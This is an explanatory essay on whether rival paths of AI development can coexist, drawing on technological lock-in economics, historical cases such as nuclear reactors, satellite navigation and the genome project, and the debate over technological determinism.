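# Can different paths of AI development coexist, and can they be steered?

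## What is a path of AI development, and what would it mean for several to coexist?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, recognising images and solving problems. Companies make the best-known systems, but universities, governments, armed forces and charitable foundations also build or fund AI, and they want different things from it. A company needs a product that customers will buy, while an army may care more about secrecy. It is unclear whether such different efforts can coexist. One might absorb the others, leave them so far behind that they stop mattering, or cause a disaster that affects everyone. It is also unclear how much governments and funders can influence the outcome.

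### What makes a path

A path of AI development is a line of AI work that keeps its own direction over years. Paths differ in who leads the work, what those people build, whom they build it for, and what rules they work under.

Two efforts can match on one of these and differ on another. Suppose an army buys a commercial language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to summarise intelligence reports. The army has its own purpose and its own rules about secrecy and command, but no technology of its own. The company decides what the next version will be like, and if that version suits the army less well, the army has to accept it or find another supplier.

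A single sponsor can also fund different technologies. In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency began paying several groups to build systems that could understand continuous speech. Most of the researchers gave their programs rules of English and contextual information, such as who was speaking and what that person might be trying to say. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, James and Janet Baker at Carnegie Mellon University, who had the same funder and goal, relied purely on statistics, such as the probability that two or three particular words would follow one another. Their approach soon outperformed the others, and the leading commercial speech program of the late 1990s grew out of it. The number of paths can therefore depend on whether we count by sponsor or by technology.

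In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi offered an explanation for why technical work holds a direction. He started from Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists in a field share a paradigm, a common sense of which problems matter and what a good answer looks like, and proposed that engineers have something similar. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) quotes his definitions. A technological paradigm is a "model" and a "pattern" for solving selected technological problems, using selected scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is "the pattern of 'normal' problem solving activity" within the paradigm.

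Computer chips are a good example. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors in a given space every 18 to 24 months. Each doubling required better materials and new methods of miniaturisation, but hardly anyone in the industry had to ask what would count as progress.

This explains how a path of AI development can hold its course without anybody enforcing it, because the people on it share a view of what users need and what counts as better. It also explains how a difference in purpose can grow into a difference in technology. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) describes how aircraft design split into a civilian and a military trajectory, each with steady improvement in the trade-offs between power, weight, speed and range. The army with the purchased model could also end up with a separate technology if its needs shaped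 later designs for long enough, though nothing guarantees that.

A trajectory is still narrower than a path, because it covers devices and what engineers know but not who owns the work or who may use it. Dosi and Nelson note that rival manufacturers' large passenger aircraft strongly resemble one another because their designers share general concepts. AI developers may likewise follow a single trajectory while having different owners, customers and rules.

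### Who has led AI since 1956

The first known use of the term "artificial intelligence" is in a 1955 proposal in which the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy wanted $13,500 for two months, but the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, the officer in charge, described the grant as "a modest gamble". The Rockefeller Archive Center calls the workshop the high point of the foundation's spending on computer science.

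Companies were involved from the start. Two of the four applicants worked in industry, Claude Shannon at Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester at IBM, and the firms paid for their own researchers to attend. IBM then lost interest, and around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. The Air Force was also already funding AI. It paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic, which many people regard as the first successful AI program. Philanthropy led AI only in that it paid for the meeting that gave the field its name.

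The large change came in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for information processing. According to the National Research Council, the agency provided most US support for AI research from then until the 1990s. One of its projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant, with few specific objectives attached. Military-funded university researchers chose most of their own problems.

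That arrangement did not last. The same funder continued to lead the work, but a change in its rules was enough to change the path. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to military functions. Programme managers now had to justify AI by its immediate value to the armed forces. By 1983 the agency was committing $1 billion over ten years to a Strategic Computing Program, whose planned products included an assistant for fighter pilots and a self-driving land vehicle. About 60 per cent of the money went to industry.

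Japan's government made its own bid for leadership in 1982, when the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer based on logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions. *Aim of the Project*, published by the project's institute, ICOT, described logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of all future information processing. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

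The plan caused alarm in the United States. American companies set up a joint research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department's new spending on intelligent machines was partly a response to Japan. Ten years later the alarm was gone. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a *New York Times* report from June 1992 that described a technological path that had seemed wise in 1982 but turned out to be at odds with the direction the computer industry took. By then the Japanese government was offering the project's software free to anyone who wanted it.

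Outside experts who evaluated the project that month were somewhat kinder. Shapiro (1992) judged that it had reached its technological goals, and that its applications had shown logic programming to be practical but had not shown "its conclusive superiority". That admission carries some weight because Shapiro had believed in the approach. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, defended the original choice, arguing that the planners had no alternative in 1982, when neural networks were still "a good seven years away". That may well be fair to the planners, but the emergence of an alternative within seven years gives some reason to doubt that a state can pick a technology and hold to it for a decade.

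Neural networks, which replaced logic, are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Deep learning, the modern form, stacks these units in many layers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point out that many of the key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but that enough data and suitable hardware, especially graphics chips developed for video games, were not available until the 2010s. Canadian research funding helped sustain the work in the meantime.

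In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, AlexNet, won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google hired AlexNet's makers the next year and bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but later became a commercial developer. Large technology companies already had the data and computing infrastructure that deep learning needs, and according to Klinger and colleagues, they recruited heavily from leading universities and produced some of the field's biggest breakthroughs. When Klinger and colleagues analyzed research papers, they found that work involving companies was more influential than academic work but less varied in its topics.

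Leadership in AI has changed hands before, passing from a loose alliance of philanthropy and industrial laboratories to the US military and then to companies. One expensive national bid for leadership failed. None of the earlier leaders kept its position simply by being first. This history is a limited guide, however, because entering the field costs far more now than it did in 1956, when a foundation could launch it for $7,500.

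### What the leaders now build

An AI developer produces a model, which is a program with many adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training sets these values by running the program on huge amounts of data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

Training takes data, algorithms and compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run models). Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, applies Dosi's idea to AI development and describes a "Big Compute" paradigm. Adding compute has improved models so dependably that developers, investors and regulators have organised around it. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago usually no longer is. Kembery cites an estimate that training a model with ten times the compute of GPT-4,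 OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might cost billions of dollars, which few organisations can pay.

Kembery reports an estimate that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to thirteen months. Any fixed level of ability therefore becomes cheaper to reach, even as the cost of reaching the frontier rises. A developer who falls behind the frontier may still build something that many people find useful.

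Latecomers can also catch up by starting from an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The publisher may keep the training data and methods private, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, so a university or ministry can keep using the model whatever the publisher does next.

The other way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook questions written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and according to Kembery they matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters on standard tests. Distillation is a cheap way to close a gap, but it makes the follower depend on the leader, because somebody has to build the stronger model first. A path that relies on distillation or on other people's open weights can have its own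 leadership, users and rules and still depend on models built by a company elsewhere.

### Three senses of coexistence

The weakest sense in which paths can coexist is bare survival, where people go on funding a path and working on it, at any scale. A path can survive like this for a long time and achieve little. From 1964 to 1983, IBM put a great deal of money and staff into building superconducting computers, made from materials that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. It hoped to multiply computing speeds by up to a hundred. The project ran alongside ordinary semiconductor chips, which physicists warned in the 1970s were close to a plateau. They were wrong, and IBM stopped. But De Liso and colleagues hesitate to call the project a failure, because in 2013 D-Wave delivered a machine that used the same type of superconducting component. Neural networks also took a long time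 to produce results, and theirs were far bigger. Bare survival can therefore be worth funding even when a path has no users.

Competitive coexistence is a stricter standard than bare survival, because a path must also stay capable enough to be a real alternative for some users or governments, though it need not match the frontier. For example, a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines may prefer a weaker model that it can run there. A practical test is whether somebody could turn down the leader's product, use the alternative, and still get the job done. The Fifth Generation project had secure funding for ten years but does not seem to have passed that test by 1992, so money alone is not enough to make a path competitive.

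Safe coexistence means that no path's accidents, attacks or haste ruin the others. It is a separate matter from how closely the paths compete. Two developers might compete closely for years because both skimp on testing, a danger that Klinger and colleagues report as a "race to the bottom" in safety. A world with one capable developer and some tiny research groups might have very little competition and still be fairly safe if that developer were careful. If it were careless, the small groups would suffer along with everyone else.

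Much of the apparent disagreement about the future of AI comes from mixing up these meanings of coexistence. Someone who cites university laboratories and national AI programmes as evidence that many paths coexist is usually talking about bare survival. Someone who replies that only a handful of companies matter is talking about competition, and they can both be right. A third person may accept both claims and still think competitive coexistence should be prevented, because a larger number of capable developers would mean more chances for a catastrophe.

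Even if everyone defined their terms carefully, people would still disagree about how far a path can fall behind before nobody would choose it, and about whether today's leaders will extend their lead. Much of this depends on whether each new user of the leading AI technology makes it more attractive to the next, until newcomers choose it even when they would otherwise have preferred something else.

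## When do rival technologies coexist, and when does one drive out the rest?

Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people use it. This can happen because of users, as when typists learn the keyboard most offices have bought, or because makers build better and cheaper versions as they gain experience. The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models competition between two such technologies. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and changing its numbers shows the conditions under which both technologies would last.

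### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, half of them preferring A and half preferring B. Each person has to choose one and keep it.

Someone who prefers technology A gets a payoff of a + r·n(A) from choosing A and b + r·n(B) from choosing B. Here a is larger than b, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r is the amount each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. For someone who prefers B, a and b swap places.

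Early on, everyone follows their own taste. But suppose A happens to get ahead. A person who prefers B can now get b + r·n(A) by choosing A, or a + r·n(B) by choosing B. Giving up B pays when

b + r·n(A) > a + r·n(B)

which rearranges to

n(A) − n(B) > (a − b)/r

People choose the technology they like less once its lead in adopters exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the benefit from each earlier adopter. In a table in *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives people a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, so the threshold is 2/0.1, or 20 adopters. If 80 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B, a person who prefers B gets 16 either way. With one more adopter, A becomes the better choice even for people who prefer B. Everybody then picks A, and each choice adds to its lead, a situation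 known as lock-in.

Luck alone can produce such a lead. The gap between A and B changes by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. By the standard mathematics of coin tossing, it takes an average of 21 × 21, or 441, arrivals for one side to get 21 ahead, and either side is equally likely to do so. In a market of 100 people, one side would get that far ahead only about 7 per cent of the time.

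Arthur concluded that knowing everyone's tastes is not enough to predict which technology will win, that the winner may not be the better one, and that the result is hard to reverse. If A leads by 50, even people who prefer B are 3 points better off with A, so a subsidy of 2 for choosing B would not persuade anyone to switch.

The model assumes that nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices to attract early users. It also assumes that people look only at past choices and do not try to guess what others will do next. Critics of the theory have concentrated on these two assumptions.

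### What lets both technologies survive

If r is zero, earlier adopters make no difference. Everyone follows their own taste forever, and each technology's share settles near half.

If r is negative, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur's earlier *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. With r at −0.1, people who prefer A switch to B once A is more than 20 ahead, so the lead shrinks. After 10,000 choices, neither technology could have much more than 50.1 per cent of the market.

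Increasing returns do not always prevent technologies from sharing a market. Stronger tastes raise the threshold for lock-in. If a − b is 4 instead of 2, a technology needs a lead of more than 40 to lock the market in, and such a lead takes about four times as long to arise by chance. If only the people who prefer A feel this strongly, B needs a lead of more than 40 to win them over, while A still needs only a little over 20 to win over B's supporters, so A takes the market about two times in three. A stubborn minority of buyers could presumably have a similar effect.

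The benefits of popularity may also run out. If each technology stops improving after its first 15 adopters, popularity can add at most 1.5, too little to outweigh a taste worth 2. Arthur noted that both technologies can share the market when improvement levels off like this.

Returns can also stay within one group. Suppose people benefit only from the choices of others who share their preference, perhaps because those who prefer A live in one country and those who prefer B live in another. After 50 people who prefer A have chosen it, the next one gets 15 from A and still only 8 from B. The same happens with B in the other country, so both technologies last, each locked in in its own country.

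Railways developed in a similar way. A new line gained a lot from matching the track width of its neighbours but very little from matching a line on another continent. According to Puffert, Australia and Argentina each still have three regional standards. This kind of coexistence can become expensive once the groups start to deal with each other. Spain's wider track became a greater burden as its economy became more integrated with the rest of Europe's, but the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion deterred the authorities from changing it.

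Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argue in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* that lock-in is easier to prevent in a large market, because a given lead is a smaller share of the total and newcomers find it harder to notice. That may be right where people choose a technology by its market share. In Arthur's model, however, their choices depend on the absolute lead, and a larger market allows more time for a lead to arise by chance.

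### Fixed costs

A market can also end up with few suppliers even when buyers don't care what other buyers have chosen. The economist John Sutton explained how in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money a firm has to spend to enter a market and cannot get back if it leaves.

In a simple version of the argument, customers spend a total of S, and N equal firms compete for it. Each firm earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost, because an extra rival takes some of the sales and pushes prices down. If S is 100 and the sunk cost is 1, there is room for 10 firms. If the market grows to 400 and the sunk cost stays the same, there is room for 20, so in this case growth brings more competition.

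Now suppose that customers strongly favour the best product, and that firms can improve theirs by spending more on research or advertising. When the market grows to 400, each firm spends 4 instead of 1 to keep up, so there is still room for only ten. Sutton called these costs endogenous, meaning that rivalry between the firms determines how much they spend. When he compared food and drink industries in several rich countries, he found that those that advertised heavily could stay concentrated even where the market was large.

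Training a frontier model looks like an endogenous sunk cost. As AI revenue grows, leading developers can spend more on the next model, and newcomers have to match that higher spending. Growth in demand therefore might not bring more developers to the frontier, though falling costs still leave room for developers behind it.

Sutton's limit applies only to firms that have to earn their money back. A government or foundation willing to lose money can stay in a market that has no room for another company.

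### Light-water reactors

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) used Arthur's model to explain why most nuclear power stations share one basic design. They use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or a combination of gas and graphite. Cowan reports that light water dominates even though experts consider it inferior to other designs.

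The US Navy gave light-water reactors their lead by choosing them for submarines. Westinghouse and General Electric learned to build these reactors on naval contracts. By the end of 1960 the Navy's programme had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, and the two firms had finished or started eight power reactors on land. Cowan cites an estimate that the experience of completing the first plant made later ones 12 per cent cheaper, and that completing the second took off another 4 per cent.

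Expectations for light-water reactors then grew faster than experience with them. In 1963 General Electric announced a station at Oyster Creek in New Jersey and promised electricity for 60 per cent less than the US Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. By 1968 the average reactor on order had a capacity of 926 megawatts, but the largest light-water reactor that had been running for at least a year had a capacity of 200. Manufacturers' promises of enormous savings were far from true, but by then the orders had given light-water reactors a lead over the other designs.

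This history fits Arthur's account of how a lead sustains itself. It is a weaker example of a small accident deciding the outcome, because the American nuclear programme was large. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war, and that about 40 per cent of the commission's research money went on power reactors. The government pushed hard in one direction, more for the sake of submarines and Cold War prestige than for cheap electricity.

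Light-water reactors did not eliminate every rival either. Canada kept its own heavy-water reactor, and Britain built gas-cooled ones that Cowan says were more reliable than other types from the mid-1980s. Publicly owned utilities in each country bought the domestic design. Like the nonstandard railway gauges, these designs survived within a protected group of users while most of the world bought light-water reactors.

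### Satellite navigation

Four global satellite navigation systems coexist, although the technology seems like a natural candidate for lock-in. The US military's Global Positioning System (GPS) was fully working by 1995, and an entire industry made receivers for it. The European Union's Galileo began offering services in 2016, China completed its worldwide BeiDou system in 2020, and Russia runs GLONASS. Many ordinary smartphones use all four.

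Arthur's model does not really apply to satellite navigation, because he counted two technologies as competing only if adopting one tends to displace the other. A phone can use several systems at once, and often works better that way because extra satellites help between tall buildings. In 2004, American and European negotiators agreed to make their civilian signals compatible. People could therefore adopt Galileo without giving up GPS.

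Users had little reason to pay for a second system, however. The European Union and China each paid for their own because they wanted a service that no foreign government could switch off. The US military ran GPS and had deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Taxpayers covered the fixed costs of the new systems, so customers did not have to.

A state can keep a rival technology going without winning a market, but only as long as it keeps paying. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, had a full set of satellites in 1995, but Russia did not pay to replace them as they failed, and within a few years the system was barely usable. Russia had restored it by 2011.

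### The human genome

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion plan to read the full sequence of human DNA. The US government was the largest funder, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the work in Britain. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a laboratory instrument manufacturer founded Celera, a company that promised to finish sooner. The public project's scientists mapped large pieces of DNA before sequencing them. Celera skipped that stage, broke the whole genome into millions of fragments and used computers to reassemble them.

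The public project responded by bringing its own deadline forward, and in June 2000 the two sides announced their drafts together at the White House. Only the public project's approach lasted. Celera had planned to sell access to its data, but the public project put its sequence online for free, usually within a day of producing it. Celera used this public data in its own assembly. Once the free version was good enough, customers had little reason to keep paying for Celera's. Celera moved into drug development and in 2005 released its human sequence to the public.

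The public genome project drove out a company's product, whereas people who worry about AI usually imagine companies driving out public research. The project did not need a head start among users, because copying a finished sequence costs almost nothing and a free supplier can serve everybody. This result may not carry over well to AI, because AI models go out of date, while the human genome only needed to be sequenced once. A public developer would have to keep paying for new models to have the same effect.

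### How often does the wrong technology win?

Arthur's claim that a market can settle on an inferior technology has drawn strong criticism, above all from the economists Liebowitz and Margolis in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but argue that these effects are often harmless, and that people often regret choices that were reasonable given what they knew at the time. They count lock-in as a market failure only if someone knew of a better option and could feasibly have brought it about but did not, which they think is rare.

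They argue this using one of Arthur's own examples. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, plus 1 for every ten people who have already chosen it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. B is better once more than 30 people use it, yet each newcomer compares the current payoffs and chooses A.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if nobody knows these numbers, choosing A was an honest mistake. Anyone who does know them can profit by buying the rights to B, selling it at a loss to the first users, and raising the price once it has overtaken A. Lock-in to A therefore requires that someone knows about this opportunity and that nobody takes it.

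The main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived there in 1977 with a larger cassette that held four hours of recording, compared with Betamax's two. People liked it better, and within months it was outselling Betamax despite Sony's head start.

The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had set a test that almost nothing could pass. It required people to know about a better arrangement, stand to gain from it even after paying every cost of moving, and still not move. Rational people would already have moved, so such cases are "as scarce as hens' teeth". David also objected to how the critics treat the cost of escape. Suppose a bad standard costs its users 80 and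 replacing it would cost 90. It now makes sense to keep the standard, but a better decision at the start might have avoided the whole loss.

In another paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David argues that a market can depend on its history without failing, so he was not claiming that lock-in is always bad. He adds that markets can also fail for reasons unrelated to their history.

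The best example of harmful lock-in may be Britain's small coal wagons, which Puffert describes. The railways kept using them until the middle of the twentieth century, although one historian estimates that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries owned many of the wagons, the law protected their rights, and a railway gained little from larger wagons until most of the old ones had gone. Britain solved the problem only after it nationalised the coal mines and the railways. Even this example might not meet the critics' standard, because nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the law earlier.

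Liebowitz and Margolis probably have the better argument about the most famous cases. They found no good evidence that Betamax was superior for home users. In the studies they cite, the best-known alternative to the QWERTY keyboard has an advantage of no more than 6 per cent, though another expert estimates about 10. Their general argument is less convincing for a new technology whose future nobody can foresee, because the argument assumes an investor with both foresight and money. Cowan's 1987 thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, gives some reason for concern about such technologies. In its simulations, stronger learning effects made a market lock in sooner and made an inferior winner more likely.

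Much of this dispute is about whether the wrong technology wins, which has little bearing on whether rivals can coexist. VHS may well have deserved to win, but it still drove Betamax out of the home video market.

### Which way the forces in AI push

The clearest case of increasing returns in AI is revenue that pays for compute. A company with more customers can buy more chips, train a better model and attract still more customers. Software tools have a similar effect. Once engineers have spent years tuning their programs to one type of chip or model architecture, a different design has to start with worse tools, however good the idea behind it. This is close to what happened with nuclear reactors, where light-water designs benefited from experience that their rivals never had the chance to gain.

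However, some of the leader's gains reach its rivals through distillation, open weights and published research. Suppose, in Arthur's model, that half of what each adopter adds to one technology also reaches the other. The advantage from each extra adopter then falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the threshold for lock-in rises from 20 to 40. If all of it reached the other technology, no lead would be large enough to cause lock-in. Developers who fear lock-in therefore have good reason to care whether leaders keep publishing and whether they can stop others from copying.

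The scarcity of chips and energy would encourage variety only if it pushed some developers towards different hardware or much smaller models. Diminishing returns keep hydroelectric power in check because dam sites become scarce only for people building dams. Most AI developers, however, want the same chips and electricity. If the leader's growth drives up the price, everyone pays more, so the increase appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Scarcity may even help the leader, who can outbid a university.

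Choosing an AI model is rarely a permanent decision. A business can use different models for different tasks, much as a phone uses several satellite navigation systems, and can often change supplier without much trouble. Lock-in is more likely where an organisation has built its records, software and staff training around a single supplier.

Demand for national control favours coexistence most clearly. A government that will not rely on a foreign supplier can use public money to cover fixed costs that a company could not recover. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff treat political decisions as able to break a lock-in between a technology and its market. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to keep developing at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their institutions grew out of different histories and are largely incompatible. This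 prediction is based on history and institutions rather than measurements, and different rules do not guarantee different technology.

Governments also change how much they value independence. In the 1950s France had its own gas-graphite reactor and hoped the rest of Europe would adopt it. It later gave up the design and built American-style light-water reactors.

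## Is the course of AI fixed in advance?

In Arthur's model, luck can decide which technology wins. Technological determinists believe instead that physics and economics settle which technologies people will build, and that nobody's choices make much difference. If they are right, governments that try to steer AI are mostly wasting their money, and developers on every path may end up building the same machines.

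### The determinist case

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is one of the bluntest statements of the view that the course of AI is fixed in advance. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to work for them.

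One argument that the course of AI is fixed starts from inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science. On this view, once the knowledge and tools for an invention exist, somebody will soon make it. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

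Barnett and colleagues also argue that isolated societies arrive at similar solutions, and infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed separately from theirs for more than 10,000 years. The Aztecs nevertheless had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army.

Barnett and colleagues say that restricting a technology is easy only when something else does the job about as well. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, and gave up within five years. Barnett and colleagues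 think a single generation of restraint on human cloning proves little against their claim, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

Some writers think countries will find AI that can do every job as hard to turn down as nuclear weapons. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to run it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. These writers expect any country that refused such machines to fall far behind, so they conclude that full automation will come whoever builds it. The only choice they see is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

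The double inventions are weaker evidence than they look. Hall and Héroult lived in industrial societies that shared the same science, as did Whittle and von Ohain, so the inventors in each pair were hardly independent of each other. A list of repeated inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't. The comparison with the Aztecs avoids the first problem, so the argument depends more on it.

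### Technologies that people left unused

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago likens the Mechanize argument to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person.

Drago points out that the Aztecs knew about the wheel and put wheels on children's toys, but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one of them more than 60 miles long, but had no carts to use on them. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of having them pull carts. Elsewhere, builders forgot how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

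These cases are strong evidence against the idea that every society develops roughly the same things in roughly the same order, but they are weaker evidence that the course of AI is still open. The Aztecs could manage without carts as long as no rival was using them to gain an advantage. AI developers watch one another closely, and a company that ignored a useful method could lose customers within months.

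### Changing the order

Drago also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, researchers can work on better cyber defences before anyone invents better attacks. This approach, called differential technology development, means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. He cites the Moon landings and renewable energy, which governments supported until it could compete with fossil fuels.

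Drago also uses AI as an example. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. Donors funded OpenAI at the start without expecting a return. He thinks that choices like these brought general AI decades closer.

That probably overstates the case. Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism as an academic and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed the timing of AI breakthroughs in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Neural networks needed cheap compute, but he argued that once it was available, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would probably have found the key ideas before long. Each breakthrough can therefore happen only within a certain period, and human choices affect when in that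 period it happens.

Falling compute requirements also limit how long a delay one developer can create by holding back. At the rate Kembery reports, the compute needed to match a given model falls about 64-fold in four years, which would put an equivalent model within reach of many other developers.

Even a few years could matter if they let a safety measure arrive in time. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car, though drivers waited decades for it. He supports this kind of work on AI but thinks it is hard to do well. It requires finding two directions that would both work, when knowing even one could be the basis of a good business, and then predicting where each would lead.

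Companies may also do the same work without any help. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Dafoe suggested that without these researchers the method might still have arrived two years later, because companies needed it to make assistants that people would use. By this reasoning, a funder should look for safety problems that companies will have no commercial reason to solve until it is too late.

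### Could anything prove the determinists wrong?

Drago argues that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. The thesis starts as a claim about technology in general and narrows to technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. If a society does not adopt a technology, a determinist can say that the advantage was too small, and if the society adopts it a thousand years later, that this was inevitable.

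This is a fair criticism of the general thesis. The prediction about AI is easier to test because Barnett and colleagues name the technology in advance, but they give no deadline for full automation.

Nuclear weapons offer a better test, since both sides would presumably agree that they give a decisive advantage. Nobody prevented their invention, which supports the determinists. But only nine states have them. Germany and Japan have the industry to build them and have chosen not to. Both have American protection, which may substitute for having their own weapons. Countries seem able to forgo even a decisive technology if they have another way to stay safe.

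Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrict a technology when a good alternative exists. Drago proposes AI that helps people do their jobs as an alternative to AI that replaces them. He expects makers of such tools to learn quickly because they can sell to a huge number of individuals, while the companies that would buy AI to automate whole jobs are fewer and slower to change. In 2025 he could also say that these tools were more useful than autonomous agents, which were still clumsy. That advantage has shrunk, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

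Drago admits that if too many people lose their jobs before these tools become competitive, those people will no longer be able to pay for them. The disagreement is therefore about how long a person with AI can stay nearly as productive as AI alone, if at all, and the examples of aluminium smelting and llamas provide little evidence on this.

### Why competition makes some choices temporary

Dafoe offers a mechanism that the Mechanize essay mostly takes for granted. He told 80,000 Hours that a new technology only gives people an option, and "military–economic competition" pushes them to take it. A group can ignore the technology until a rival gains an advantage from it, but then has to adopt it or lose resources to the rival. In Britain, for instance, many small local power stations suited a tradition of local democracy. They lasted until the extra cost became too great in wartime, when the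 country moved towards a national grid.

His main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without modern firearms for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. Within about 15 years the old government had fallen, and the new one set out to learn all it could from Western industry. Japan had been free to do without guns only as long as stronger countries left it alone, and being an island probably helped.

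*Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) asks why Japan succeeded in modernising its state while China under the Qing dynasty failed. Foreign powers threatened both countries, so outside pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Dafoe's mechanism allows for failure, because groups that do not adapt lose out to those that do, but it does not predict which groups will adapt.

Dafoe thinks determinism holds better at large scales than at small ones. Historians who study an invention closely find people arguing, making mistakes and abandoning designs, and tend to conclude that things could have gone differently, while those who look at whole civilisations over centuries see steady trends. He compares them to scientists studying water, who can be right both that wind and stones make waves and that the water rises and falls with the Moon.

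There is some evidence for patterns at the largest scale. According to Big Think, Peter Turchin and colleagues studied military technology over 10,000 years in ten world regions and found that the main forces behind its development were population size, advances in non-military technology, and how well connected places were. No ruler could easily change such broad conditions, though the study covers only societies before industrialisation.

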